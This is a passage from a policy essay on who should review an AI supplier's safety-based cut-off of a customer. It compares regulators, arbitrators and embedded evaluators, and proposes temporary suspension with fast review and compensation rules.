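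Those steps help a company defend itself, but a deployer with a few weeks of cash cannot wait for them. ITPro's *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator* reports that even after the CMA proposed designating Microsoft, a technology trade group complained that the regulator had set no firm timetable for dealing with software licensing. Interim orders, like those in the WhatsApp case, are faster but harder to obtain.

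An AI safety body, such as the UK AI Security Institute, can test whether a model helps people break into computers, but it is less suited to judging whether the supplier wants a customer's business. An arbitrator, a private judge whom the two companies agree to obey, could decide both questions with help from experts. An embedded evaluator, an outside specialist who works inside a developer with access to its models and staff, would already know where to find many of the records.

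| Who decides | Speed | Expertise | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition authority | Months or years; faster for interim orders | Strong on markets, limited on AI danger | Independent of both companies, but works within government priorities |
| AI safety body | Days or weeks if it already has access to the model | Strong on AI danger, limited on markets | Independent of both companies, but may need the developer's cooperation and is usually part of government |
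| Arbitrator | As fast as the contract requires | Depends on who the companies choose | Usually paid by the companies; the public has no seat |
| Embedded evaluator | Fastest at finding facts | Strong on one developer's systems | Weak if the developer can end its access or funding |

Embedded evaluators look fastest, but METR's investigation of Anthropic's research took 11 weeks even with deep access. Investigating a single cut-off, however, would involve a narrower question. An evaluator inside the developer would also hear mostly the developer's account and would not know how long the customer needed to switch.

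Dividing the decision would let each body do what it does best. The evaluator could preserve the records and report the facts within days, and a safety body could say whether those facts showed a serious danger. An arbitrator or a specialist court could then decide what should happen to the customer. A competition authority could later review many decisions to look for a supplier whose safety concerns nearly always involved rivals.

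The contract is the weak point, because a supplier could write standard terms that let it choose the arbitrator or limit the evidence. Legislators could prevent this by requiring a neutral reviewer for suppliers above a certain size and giving that reviewer access to the records even if the supplier objects.

### Suspend first, review soon

An emergency rule could let a supplier suspend access at once, as long as it sends its reasons to the reviewer the same day. The supplier would have two days to hand over its evidence, and the reviewer would have two weeks to decide. The suspension should cover only the service that seems dangerous, leaving an older or more restricted model available if possible.

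If the reviewer cannot decide in time, ordinary services could return while the most dangerous capability stays off. The customer would lose less while it waited, and a supplier could not extend the suspension simply by sending poor evidence. The reviewer might extend its deadline only for a danger that could cause irreversible harm.

Requiring suppliers to compensate customers would discourage false emergencies. Suppose a supplier would gain 50 from an invented safety concern if nobody exposed it, but only 2 if the reviewer exposed it and restored access after two weeks. With an 80% chance of exposure, the supplier could expect to gain 11.6. If it had to pay the customer slightly more than 14.5 whenever it lost the review, inventing the concern would no longer be profitable.

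A sincere supplier would have only a 10% chance of losing, so the same rule would cost it about 1.5 on average. That is small compared with being responsible for a disaster. But if other people would bear the harm, even this expected cost might persuade the supplier to leave a suspicious customer connected. A public fund could pay for honest mistakes, while suppliers that concealed evidence or invented a danger would pay the costs themselves.

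Suspension with later review works best when the customer can survive the wait. The deployer that needs eight weeks to switch might get through two weeks on an older model, especially if it could use the time to prepare a replacement. A deployer whose users leave after two days would be ruined before the reviewer finished, so it would need a temporary service or an immediate payment.

A short review would not settle every safety question either. Investigators can check within days whether an account sent requests for malicious code, but they may not be able to tell in two weeks whether an unfinished model will become dangerous, and an order to resume its training could be a serious mistake. The law would have to specify in advance who bears the risk of that uncertainty. It could favour the customer for ordinary commercial uses and the supplier for a few capabilities that might cause mass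 harm.

A developer can usually restart a paused training run from a saved copy, but a hospital using one of the developer's existing models may need an answer now. The cloud provider should therefore try to stop the run without cutting off users of existing models. Since the provider cannot easily stop one model without stopping the others, it might have to ask the developer to pause the run and let an evaluator confirm the pause. If the developer refused, the provider could stop the run only by cutting off the hospital too.
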